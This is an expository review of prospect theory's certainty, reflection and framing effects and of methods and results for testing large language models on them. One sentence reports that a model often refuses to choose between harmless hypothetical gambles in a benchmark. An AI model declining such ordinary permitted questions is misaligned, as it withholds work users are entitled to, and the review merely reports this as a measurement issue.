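# Prospect theory tests of consistency in large language models: certainty, reflection and framing effects

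## Prospect theory and the three effects

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979, after finding that people depart from the standard economic theory of rational choice in predictable ways. Three of these departures have become tests of consistency. In the certainty effect, people give an outcome extra weight because it is certain. In the reflection effect, their attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses. In the framing effect, they choose differently when the wording changes but the outcomes stay the same. Researchers now give large language models the same problems they give people, to test whether the models' choices are consistent.

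Economists treat the choice between a certain 3,000 and a good chance of 4,000 as a matter of taste, so neither answer is wrong. The tests are meant to detect sets of choices that no single taste could produce.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A prospect, or gamble, is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities, such as an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 20% chance of nothing. A prospect with only one possible outcome, such as 3,000 for certain, is called the sure option.

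The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each payoff times its probability. For the 80% chance of 4,000, it is 0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 3,200. A risk-neutral agent always takes the higher expected value, and would therefore choose the gamble over 3,000 for sure. Most people would take the 3,000, which is consistent with the standard theory. That theory replaces each payoff x with u(x), the utility of that payoff to the agent, and the probability-weighted sum is then the prospect's expected utility. If each extra 1,000 adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk averse, and 3,000 for sure can have a higher expected utility than the gamble.

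Expected utility theory lets the utility function u take almost any shape, but it weights each outcome by exactly its stated probability. This weighting rests on the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers prospect A to prospect B. Now add a coin toss. On heads, the agent receives whichever of the two it chose, and on tails it receives a third prospect C regardless. The axiom requires the agent to still prefer A, because the tails branch is the same either way. The same holds for a biased coin and for any C.

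### The certainty effect

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky put two choices to 95 respondents. The payoffs were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds.

- Between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% took the sure option.
- Between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000.

Each choice looks sensible by itself. To see the trouble, set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because a utility scale has no natural zero. Someone who makes the majority choice both times must satisfy two conditions:

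u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) / u(4,000) > 0.80

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) / u(4,000) < 0.80

The ratio can't be both above and below 0.80, so no utility function fits, however risk averse the person is. The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities cut to a quarter. This is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first choice and a 75% chance of nothing. It is therefore the biased coin of the independence axiom, with "nothing" in place of C. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect. It belongs to a family of violations that the French economist Maurice Allais discovered in the 1950s.

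Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, ran a version with real money for one participant in ten. In one group, 78% took $30 for sure over an 80% chance of $45. In another, only 42% took a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45. A third group faced a two-stage game. It had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offered either $30 for sure or an 80% chance of $45. Participants had to choose between these options before the first stage. This game has the same payoffs and probabilities as the second group's problem, yet 74% chose the $30, close to the 78% who chose it when it was certain. Tversky and Kahneman called this pseudocertainty. It suggests that describing an outcome as certain affects people's choices even when the outcome is not certain.

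### The reflection effect

Kahneman and Tversky also tested the same choices with losses in place of gains. When respondents chose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, although its expected loss was larger (3,200). When both probabilities were divided by four, 58% preferred a 25% chance of losing 3,000 to a 20% chance of losing 4,000. Most respondents had chosen the sure gain, but an even larger majority rejected the sure loss. This reversal is the reflection effect. The certainty effect also occurs with losses, but in the opposite direction, because certainty makes a gain more attractive and a loss harder to accept.

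Reflection does not by itself violate the independence axiom. A person whose utility function is concave above their present wealth and convex below it would be cautious about gains and bold about losses without contradiction. The difficulty is that the inflection point would have to move whenever the person's wealth changed.

The combination can also be costly, as Tversky and Kahneman showed by asking 150 people to make two decisions at the same time. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% gambled. Most people (73%) did both. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever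 happens. When another 86 people were shown the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one.

### The framing effect

The best-known framing problem comes from the same 1981 article. Respondents imagine that the United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 respondents read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme and 28% chose the second.

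A second group, of 155, read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the first and 78% the second.

The framing gap measures the effect as the share choosing the sure option under gain wording minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Since 200 saved out of 600 is 400 dead out of 600, the two groups faced the same problem. This makes the framing effect the hardest of the three to defend as rational. A critic of the independence axiom can argue that the choices between 3,000 and 4,000 are different problems and deserve different answers, but that argument doesn't work for the two disease problems, at least if preferences are supposed to be about what happens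 to people.

### The value function and the weighting function

Prospect theory modifies expected utility theory in two ways. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, rather than by the agent's final position. It also multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, a distorted version of the stated probability.

The formulas in common use come from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions and had them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a range of sure amounts. The point at which a student switched gave the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount worth exactly as much to that student as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman then fitted two functions to each student's answers. With the median parameters, the value function is

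v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

and the weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 makes sensitivity diminish with distance from the reference point, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. The factor 2.25, written lambda, measures loss aversion. It makes a loss count a little over twice as much as a gain of the same size, though whether people are loss averse in general is now in dispute. The weighting function leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. For gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.13 and an 80% chance about 0.61.

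For a prospect with one nonzero payoff, the value is w(p) × v(x). Prospects with several such payoffs need a longer rule, which applies the weighting function to cumulative probabilities, but the 1979 problems do not require it. The table shows the calculations for these problems, next to the share of people who chose each option in 1979.

| Option | Weight | Value of the payoff | Value of the option | Chosen by |
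|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 | 80% |
| 80% chance to gain 4,000 | 0.607 | 1,478 | 898 | 20% |
| 25% chance to gain 3,000 | 0.291 | 1,148 | 334 | 35% |
| 20% chance to gain 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,478 | 386 | 65% |
| Lose 3,000 for sure | 1 | −2,583 | −2,583 | 8% |
| 80% chance to lose 4,000 | 0.669 | −3,327 | −2,225 | 92% |
| 25% chance to lose 3,000 | 0.294 | −2,583 | −758 | 58% |
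| 20% chance to lose 4,000 | 0.257 | −3,327 | −855 | 42% |

The option with the higher value is the majority choice in all four pairs. For gains, the sure option has a value of 1,148, compared with 898 for the gamble. After the probabilities are scaled down, the chance of 4,000 has the higher value, 386 compared with 334.

The weighting function alone produces the certainty effect. Going from certainty to a 25% chance cuts the weight on 3,000 from 1 to 0.291, a loss of 71%. Going from 80% to 20% cuts the weight on 4,000 from 0.607 to 0.261, a loss of only 57%. Both probabilities fall by a factor of four, but the option that had been certain loses more weight. Preferences reverse whenever v(3,000)/v(4,000), which is 0.776 here, lies between w(0.80)/w(1) = 0.607 and w(0.20)/w(0.25) = 0.897. With undistorted probabilities, both limits would be 0.80, so no reversal could occur, whatever the curve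 of the value function. With the curve used here, the 80% chance of 4,000 would then be worth 1,183 against 1,148 for the certain 3,000, and the agent would choose the 4,000 gamble both times.

Both functions contribute to the reflection effect. The value function flattens as gains or losses grow, which favours the sure option among gains and the gamble among losses. Underweighting high probabilities has the same effect. In this example the weighting again accounts for most of the effect, since a value function with exponent 0.88 is nearly straight. Loss aversion contributes nothing, because when every payoff is a loss, 2.25 multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It matters for gambles that mix gains with losses. For example, the median student wanted a possible gain of $101 before accepting an even chance of losing $50.

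Framing depends on the reference point. "Saved" suggests a comparison with 600 deaths, which makes every outcome a gain, while "die" suggests a comparison with no deaths, which makes every outcome a loss. The 1992 parameters describe choices about money, so applying them to lives is only an illustration, but they predict the right preference in both frames. Saving 200 people for sure scores 106 against 94 for the gamble, and 400 certain deaths score −439 against −353 for the gamble. Prospect theory predicts the choice once someone has adopted a reference point, but it is much less useful for predicting which one they will adopt, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of framing.

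Because people overweight small probabilities, their attitudes to risk reverse when the chance is small. The median student valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at $78, below its expected value of $95, but valued a 5% chance at $14, nearly three times its expected value. For losses, a 95% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $84 for sure, and a 5% chance was as bad as losing $8. The theory therefore predicts caution about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses. A reflection test that uses only high probabilities covers half of this fourfold pattern.

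### How well the effects hold up in people

In 2020, researchers gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Nearly all the original majority preferences reappeared, mostly by smaller margins.

Tversky and Kahneman reported the disease reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians. In 1992 they listed framing effects among the findings that a number of experiments had confirmed, with both real and hypothetical payoffs. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than the 50-point gap, which comes from two classroom samples.

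Reflection is strong at high probabilities but doubtful at low ones. In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the full fourfold pattern, but Tversky and Kahneman warned that the theory does not imply perfect reflection, in which every preference between two gains would reverse for the matching losses. Oliver (2021), in *Reflecting on reflection*, says direct tests of the full pattern are scarce and their results mixed. In Oliver's money experiment, 60 postgraduates and university staff valued chances of between 10% and 90% of gaining or losing £100, £10,000 or £1 million (with real payments scaled down to at most £1 a question). They sought risk when a loss was likely, whatever the stake. At 10% they were often close to risk neutral, whereas the theory predicts risk seeking for gains and risk aversion for losses. Oliver suggests that 10% may not have been low enough. A similar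 group of 60, answering questions about months of life, did show the full pattern. Both groups were small convenience samples, and Oliver treats the results as only illustrative.

The certainty effect is the most studied and most disputed of the three. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations and found that the effect depends systematically on how experimenters set up the choice. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016), in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, found in seven studies with 2,391 participants that the effect was smaller, though still present, when people chose between gambles that would be played many times.

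A more basic objection is that the effect might be noise, since people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a person obeys expected utility but makes random errors of a fixed size. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in utility to a quarter, while the errors stay the same size, so the choices move closer to 50-50. Under the usual logistic model of error, an 80% majority for the sure 3,000 would shrink to about 59% for the 25% chance of 3,000. This would look like a certainty effect even though the person's preferences obey expected utility. Errors of a fixed size don't explain why the share fell below half, to 35%, in 1979, but looser assumptions about error can. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer the 3,000 option in both pairs, but make no errors in the first and answer at random in the second, while the other third prefer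 the 4,000 gamble in both and make no errors. The share for 3,000 then drops from two-thirds to one-third.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to get around the problem by asking for amounts instead of choices. Participants stated what sure payment would be as good as an 80% chance of the larger prize, and what payment, if they had a 25% chance of receiving it, would be as good as a 20% chance of that prize. Someone who obeys expected utility gives the same amount both times, apart from error. The 900 online participants showed no systematic sign of the preference that the certainty effect implies.

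Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) defend the effect in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, one of two such replies. They argue that valuations introduce their own biases and that the better test is whether the majority choice switches between the paired problems, as it did in 1979. Under many standard models of error, an agent who obeys expected utility cannot produce this switch. By this stricter test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

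The other reply uses response times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make every choice 11 times. They counted a student as having a preference only if, by every point in the response time, the student had chosen one option at least as often as the other. Such a preference holds for any pattern of error in a very broad class of models. Among students with a clear preference in both halves of one set of gambles, 9% preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, and 61% did so after scaling. The other two sets gave similar results. This is probably the best evidence that some people really hold the inconsistent preferences, though it comes from students at a single university.

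Much of the remaining disagreement is about which payoffs and probabilities to test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that follows prospect theory exactly, using 3,645 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. Its preferences reversed in only 383 of them, all with the sure payment within about 20% of the gamble's expected value. The 1979 pair is well within that range, with a sure payment of 3,000 and an expected value of 3,200. An experimenter who picks numbers arbitrarily should therefore expect few reversals, even from an agent that follows prospect theory exactly. It is also uncertain whether prospect theory is the right explanation. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped people's preferences across a wide range of payoffs and probabilities and found regularities that none of the leading alternatives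 to expected utility could fit.

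## How the effects become tests for language models

People tire of questions and remember their earlier answers, which limits what an experimenter can ask them. A researcher can give a language model the same problem hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation that includes nothing from the earlier ones. The difficult parts are wording the problems and scoring the answers. The same pair of answers can count as perfectly consistent under one current scoring method and as a complete failure under another.

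### From a pair of problems to a score

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, followed a procedure typical of the field. They started with two problems much like the 1981 disease problem. The problems have the same introduction and differ only in whether they describe the outcomes as people saved or as deaths.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model it was a participant in a decision-making study, showed it the scenario with two options, and asked it to reply with only the letter A or B. They randomly labeled the sure option A or B. Each model answered each prompt 30 times, each time in a new conversation. If a reply named both letters or neither, the researchers asked once more for a single letter. They then calculated how often the model chose the sure option under each wording. In other conditions, the model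 could first open "information cards" with more detail about the options.

Prompts differ considerably between studies. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked models to answer with a letter alone, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) phrased its lottery questions as requests for advice from someone choosing between two ways to receive money. A model might reasonably choose more cautiously with a user's money than with an imaginary payoff of its own, so results from the two kinds of prompt are not directly comparable.

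How researchers handle unusable answers can also affect the result. Ge and colleagues leave them out and calculate shares from the rest. This is harmless when such answers are rare, as they were for Chandramouli and Gernand, who needed only 18 retries in 8,639 runs with cards. It is riskier when a model often refuses to choose, as *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 does. If refusals are more common when the prompt mentions deaths, leaving them out could create or hide a difference between the two wordings.

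### Framing tests and reflection tests

Papers often use the word "framing" for two different tests. In a framing test, the outcomes are identical and only their description changes. A consistent agent therefore chooses the same option twice, whatever its attitude to risk. (An agent that is indifferent between the options may choose either, but the wording should not affect which one.)

In a reflection test, every gain becomes a loss of the same size. Laury and Holt (2005) created their test for human participants by "reflecting all payoffs around zero". The two problems have different outcomes, so an expected-value maximiser switches options between them. In the 1979 problems, it would choose an 80% chance of gaining 4,000 over a sure gain of 3,000, but a sure loss of 3,000 over an 80% chance of losing 4,000.

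Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article that had labelled framing effects as reflection effects. Researchers studying language models tend to do the reverse and label reflection effects as framing effects. Ge and colleagues describe their "frame consistency" measure as the effect of "gain vs. loss framing of otherwise identical prospects", but the problems in their appendix turn gains into losses. In one pair, the gain version offers a sure 3,500 or an 80% chance of 5,000, and the loss version makes both amounts losses. Gaining 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes rather than different descriptions of the same outcome, so this is a reflection test. Chandramouli and Gernand nevertheless cite it as an earlier test of gain-loss framing and compare their own results with it.

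Reflection and framing tests can both replace gains with losses, but a framing test keeps the final amounts the same. Adding up what the agent has at the end under each option therefore shows which test it is. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used a pair of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. In one, the agent has been given $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for sure and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the other, it has been given $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The second problem replaces gains with losses, as in a reflection test, but the larger initial gift offsets the change. In both problems the agent ends with either $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so the pair is a framing test.

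A certainty test changes the probabilities but not the payoffs or their signs. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the same payoff before and after the experimenter scales the probabilities down.

### Scoring the four possible answer patterns

Let g be the share of answers that choose the sure option under gains, and l the share that choose it under losses. The framing gap is

g − l

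and Ge and colleagues' frame consistency, for one pair of problems, is

1 − |g − (1 − l)|

A model's overall score is the average over all pairs. The formula works with either option as the reference, so it also covers pairs in which neither option is certain.

Bini and colleagues instead label each pair of answers "rational" if an agent with rational preferences would give it, "human-like" if it is the irrational answer that most people gave in the original experiment, and "other" otherwise. The table applies all three methods to a model that always answers the same way. The last column shows what kind of agent would produce the pattern in a reflection test between 3,500 for sure and an 80% chance of 5,000.

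| Choice under gains | Choice under losses | Framing gap (points) | Frame consistency | Three-way label | Agent in the reflection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Sure | 0 | 0 | Rational | Cautious about gains and losses |
| Sure | Gamble | +100 | 1 | Human-like | Follows prospect theory |
| Gamble | Sure | −100 | 1 | Other | Maximises expected value |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0 | 0 | Other | Seeks risk in gains and losses |

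The framing gap and frame consistency lead to different conclusions in every row. A model with a full reflection effect, which chooses the sure option under gains and the gamble under losses, scores a perfect 1 for frame consistency but has the largest possible framing gap. A model that always chooses the sure option has no framing gap but scores 0 for frame consistency.

Ge and colleagues' formula treats switching as consistent because their benchmark is an expected-value maximiser, which switches when the signs flip. But the formula ignores the direction of the switch. Their three pairs are the pair above; a 33% chance of 100 against a 34% chance of 96; and a 10% chance of 7 against a 20% chance of 4. An expected-value maximiser and an agent that follows prospect theory with the median parameters from 1992 both switch options in all three pairs, so both score exactly 1, even though they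 switch in opposite directions in two of the pairs. A high score therefore cannot show that a model is free of the reflection effect. Showing that requires looking at the choices themselves, or at Ge and colleagues' separate measure of how closely a model's choices correlate with the expected-value maximiser's.

The formula also gives the lowest score to an agent that is cautious about both gains and losses. Expected utility theory allows this pattern, and Laury and Holt found it to be the most common one among people playing for cash.

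Using frame consistency on a true framing test would be a serious mistake. The original disease problem is the best-known example of inconsistency between frames, with a framing gap of 50 points, yet its frame consistency would be 1 − |0.72 − (1 − 0.22)| = 0.94, which is nearly perfect.

The three-way label has a different weakness in that it mixes a test of consistency with a preference for caution. In Bini and colleagues' problem, the gamble and the sure option have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent and a risk-seeking agent gambles both times. Both agents are consistent, but the label "rational" requires choosing the sure option twice. Gambling twice is labelled "other", as is the clearly inconsistent pattern of gambling for gains and taking the sure loss. Reporting how often each of the four patterns occurs would avoid this problem.

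Real models do not always give the same answer, and mixed answers can be misleading too. A model that chooses at random has g = l = 0.5, which in the long run gives it the best score on both measures, a framing gap of 0 and a frame consistency of 1. Ge and colleagues therefore also report decisiveness, the share of answers that match the model's more frequent choice, averaged over all conditions. Decisiveness is 0.5 for random choice and 1 for a model whose answer never varies within a condition.

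### Option order and labels

Some models favour whichever option comes first or is labelled with a particular letter. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of choices between earlier and later rewards, tests for this by reversing the order of the options and by replacing the labels a and b with x and y. If a model's choice changes, it is responding to the order or the labels, so its answer is weak evidence of what it prefers.

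Researchers usually randomise the order of the options or run both orders equally often, which removes order bias from the framing gap. A model that always picks the first option will then choose the sure option half the time under each wording, for a gap of zero. Order bias can still affect frame consistency, because Ge and colleagues define that measure over conditions that include the order of the options. If they compare gains with losses separately for each order, as the definition implies, a model that always picks the first option will make the same choice under gains and losses and score 0. Low frame consistency can then be a sign of order bias, so it is best read alongside the order consistency score.

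### Paraphrases and mirrored scenarios

With only one pair of prompts, researchers cannot separate the effect of gain or loss wording from the effect of the particular sentences used. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their four original scenarios, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Without information cards, the framing gap varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Mikaelson and colleagues took a single gamble, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and wrote 37 versions that rephrase it (for example, "5 in 10 times" for "50%") and 31 that add a detail that should not matter, such as a financial adviser who will review the answer.

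Mirrored scenarios separate the effect of wording from the effect of topic. Chandramouli and Gernand's original set described an outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses. A model that takes more risks with forests than with people would show a gap between gains and losses on this set even if wording had no effect on its choices. The researchers therefore rewrote every scenario in the opposite wording, so that each topic appears once as a gain and once as a loss. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could open cards, their gaps were at most 2 points on the original scenarios and between 7 and 29 points on the mirrored ones.

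It is hard to write gain and loss versions of a problem that are exactly equivalent. "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, whereas "400 people will die" does. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the two may not read as exact complements. Part of any gap between answers to the two versions could therefore come from what the reader infers about the people left unmentioned.

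### Repeated answers and temperature

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a test of wording effects needs to measure how often that happens. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on decisions in medicine, finance, careers and law, stating a probability either as a chance of success or as the equivalent chance of failure. Two answers disagreed in 7% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34% when it was opposite, so only the 27-point difference is evidence that wording affected the advice.

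Such a baseline matters most for scores that use absolute differences, because noise makes those differences larger on average. Ge and colleagues collected 10 answers per condition. With that many answers, a model that chose at random, with no order bias, would still show an average difference of about 18 percentage points between the two orders, and so would score about 0.82 for order consistency instead of 1. Ge and colleagues say that raising the number of answers to 50 changed their conclusions little. The framing gap is a signed difference, so noise averages out over many pairs.

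The amount of noise depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and chooses the sure option with probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

For example, a model that chooses the sure option 60% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording at temperature 1 has a framing gap of 20 points. At temperature 0.5 the shares become 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so the gap is 100 points. Ge and colleagues used temperature 1, Bini and colleagues 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues 0, so the sizes of their effects should not be compared. The formula does not cover models that reason at length before answering, because the randomness then affects the reasoning as well. In practice,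 temperature 0 does not remove all noise, as shown by the 7% disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used that setting.

### One conversation or two

Bini and colleagues put both problems into one prompt and told the model to treat each scenario as completely separate. They did so because the original experiment asked the same people both questions, and they count each of their 100 calls to a model as one participant. They can therefore see which pattern of answers each call produced. But when the model generates its second answer, its context already contains both problems, its first choice and its explanation of that choice. It could detect that the problems match, or simply repeat its first choice.

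Separate conversations prevent this, and they are closer to ordinary use, in which a user rarely asks the same question in two wordings. But the researcher can then compare only overall shares, because individual answers under gains cannot be paired with individual answers under losses.

The choice can matter even for a recent model. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a series of sure amounts as alternatives to their 20-token gamble, either all in one conversation or each in its own. For Claude Opus 5 this changed the gamble's certainty equivalent by almost 1.5 tokens, on a gamble with an expected value of 10. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 it made no difference. (Mikaelson and colleagues' text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but on their measures higher figures mean less stability.)

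### "Uncertain" as an answer

Most tests force a choice between two options. Zhang and colleagues allowed "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and counted two kinds of inconsistency. A category change is any difference between the answers to the two wordings, and a direct reversal is a switch between yes and no. Across seven models, the recommendation changed category in 32% of cases, almost always to or from "uncertain", and reversed in fewer than 1%. A forced choice would have turned each "uncertain" into a yes or a no, and it is not obvious which. The difference between "no" and "uncertain" may matter a great deal to someone asking for advice, so reporting both scores seems right.

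### How small a gap counts as none

Whether a gap is statistically significant depends on the number of runs as well as the gap's size. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore set a threshold of 10 points in a written plan, after a first round of 360 runs and before the other 11,160. They call a model "swayed" if its gap is at least 10 points and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. They call it "within threshold" if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10, and "inconclusive" in all other cases. With four cards, for example, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 4.2 points and an interval from 0.3 to 9.4, so the gap is probably real but counts as within threshold.

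This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is consistent, as it should if people are going to rely on the model. It also requires a lot of data. With 120 runs per wording and shares near 50%, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured gap of zero would be inconclusive. About 190 runs per wording would be enough to make that result conclusive. The 10-point margin is a judgement, as Chandramouli and Gernand say.

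Fish and colleagues handle noise differently, by excluding models that score below set minimums for competence and reliability. This suits their aim of comparing attitudes to risk among models that have them, but it would not suit a test of consistency because it removes the models most likely to fail.

### New problems in place of famous ones

The disease problem and the 1979 choices appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the usual human answer or the textbook's criticism of it. Researchers therefore change the numbers or the story. Ge and colleagues used problems "similar to (but not duplicates of)" the classics, but some are very close. For example, their choice between a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96 is a 1979 problem with every payoff divided by 25.

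New numbers can also remove the effect that the test is meant to detect. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory and expected value predict the same choices in this 33% and 34% pair, for both gains and losses, so the pair can't distinguish between them. Ge and colleagues' other two pairs can. Anyone who writes new problems should make this calculation before running the test, because a model that shows no effect on a badly chosen pair may still be inconsistent.

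## The certainty effect in language models

A certainty-effect test needs two linked choices, one with a sure option and one without. In the 1979 pair, the first choice is between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000. The second choice has the same payoffs, but both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. An agent that obeys expected utility prefers the same payoff both times, so two of the four possible answer pairs violate expected utility.

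| Choice when 3,000 is certain | Choice after scaling down | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | Consistent |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | Consistent |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | Violation in the usual human direction (the certainty effect) |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | Violation in the reverse direction |

The Allais problem links its two choices differently. The first is between 2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second removes a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Economists call a reversal between these two choices the common consequence effect. With u(0) = 0, the difference in expected utility between the options in the first choice is

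u(2,400) − [0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)] = 0.34 × u(2,400) − 0.33 × u(2,500)

The right-hand side is also the difference in the second choice, so an agent that maximises expected utility must prefer the same payoff in both choices.

A single choice can't reveal a certainty effect, although some papers define it as if it could. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) calls it "the tendency of agents to prefer certain outcomes to risky outcomes". That is ordinary risk aversion, which expected utility theory permits. (The definition that Bini and colleagues put in one of their prompts, that people give certain outcomes too much weight relative to probable ones, is closer.)

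### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, ran the first well-known test, using Davinci, the most capable of the four GPT-3 models then available. They asked the model which of two options it preferred, labelled the options F and J, and ended the prompt just before the answer letter. They measured the probability that the model would continue with F, and counterbalanced the order of the options. The table gives the probability of choosing the riskier option, which has the larger but less likely payoff.

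| Payoffs | When the alternative is certain | When neither option is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2,400 or 2,500 | 20% | 39% |
| Gain of 3,000 or 4,000 | 28% | 22% |
| Loss of 3,000 or 4,000 | 69% | 38% |

Binz and Schulz's figures give mixed support to their conclusion that GPT-3 had a certainty effect, as people do. GPT-3 shifts in the human direction in the first and third rows, but slightly the other way in the second, the 1979 pair. Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test requires the more likely answer to change, which happens only in the loss problem. At temperature 0, an experimenter would therefore have seen no violation for gains.

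Random error can imitate a certainty effect, but it does not seem to explain GPT-3's choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that a model answering with a single token (a word or part of a word) chooses exactly as if it added random errors of a fixed size to each option's score. This assumption is disputed for people, but it holds for language models because of how the software samples an answer. If GPT-3's scores had been proportional to expected utility, cutting the probabilities to a quarter would have moved its 28% to about 44% and its 69% to about 55%. In the Allais problem, the difference in expected utility stays the same, so the share should have stayed at 20%. None of these predictions is close to the actual result.

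The departures are therefore probably more than sampling noise, but they may have little to do with certainty. Each problem had only one wording, and GPT-3 was very sensitive to wording. It answered a well-known logic puzzle about four cards correctly until Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards. They also warned that GPT-3's training data might have included many of the classic problems.

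In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, on the Allais problem. Unlike the previous generation, the model violated independence in the reverse direction, becoming more risk averse where people become more risk seeking. The paper presents this result as a warning to developers who use language models to generate human-like data. According to *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, GPT-4 showed neither pattern and passed both the common ratio and the common consequence versions of the problem, but it failed the Ellsberg paradox, a test of how people treat unknown probabilities.

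An early test of ChatGPT had also found answers roughly in line with the independence axiom, but it was much easier. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2* (2023), the prompt stated that the user preferred a watch to an egg. It then asked which of two bets to take: an even chance of a watch or a computer, or an even chance of an egg or a computer. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. This tests whether a model can apply the axiom to someone else's stated preference. It doesn't test the certainty effect, because neither option has a certain outcome.

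### Which "independence" the 2026 studies test

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested small open models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, against four axioms that together imply expected utility. One of these is independence, which the certainty effect violates. It tested independence by comparing a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both were mixed with the same third lottery, and counting how often the model kept its preference. Across the four axioms, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that did not.

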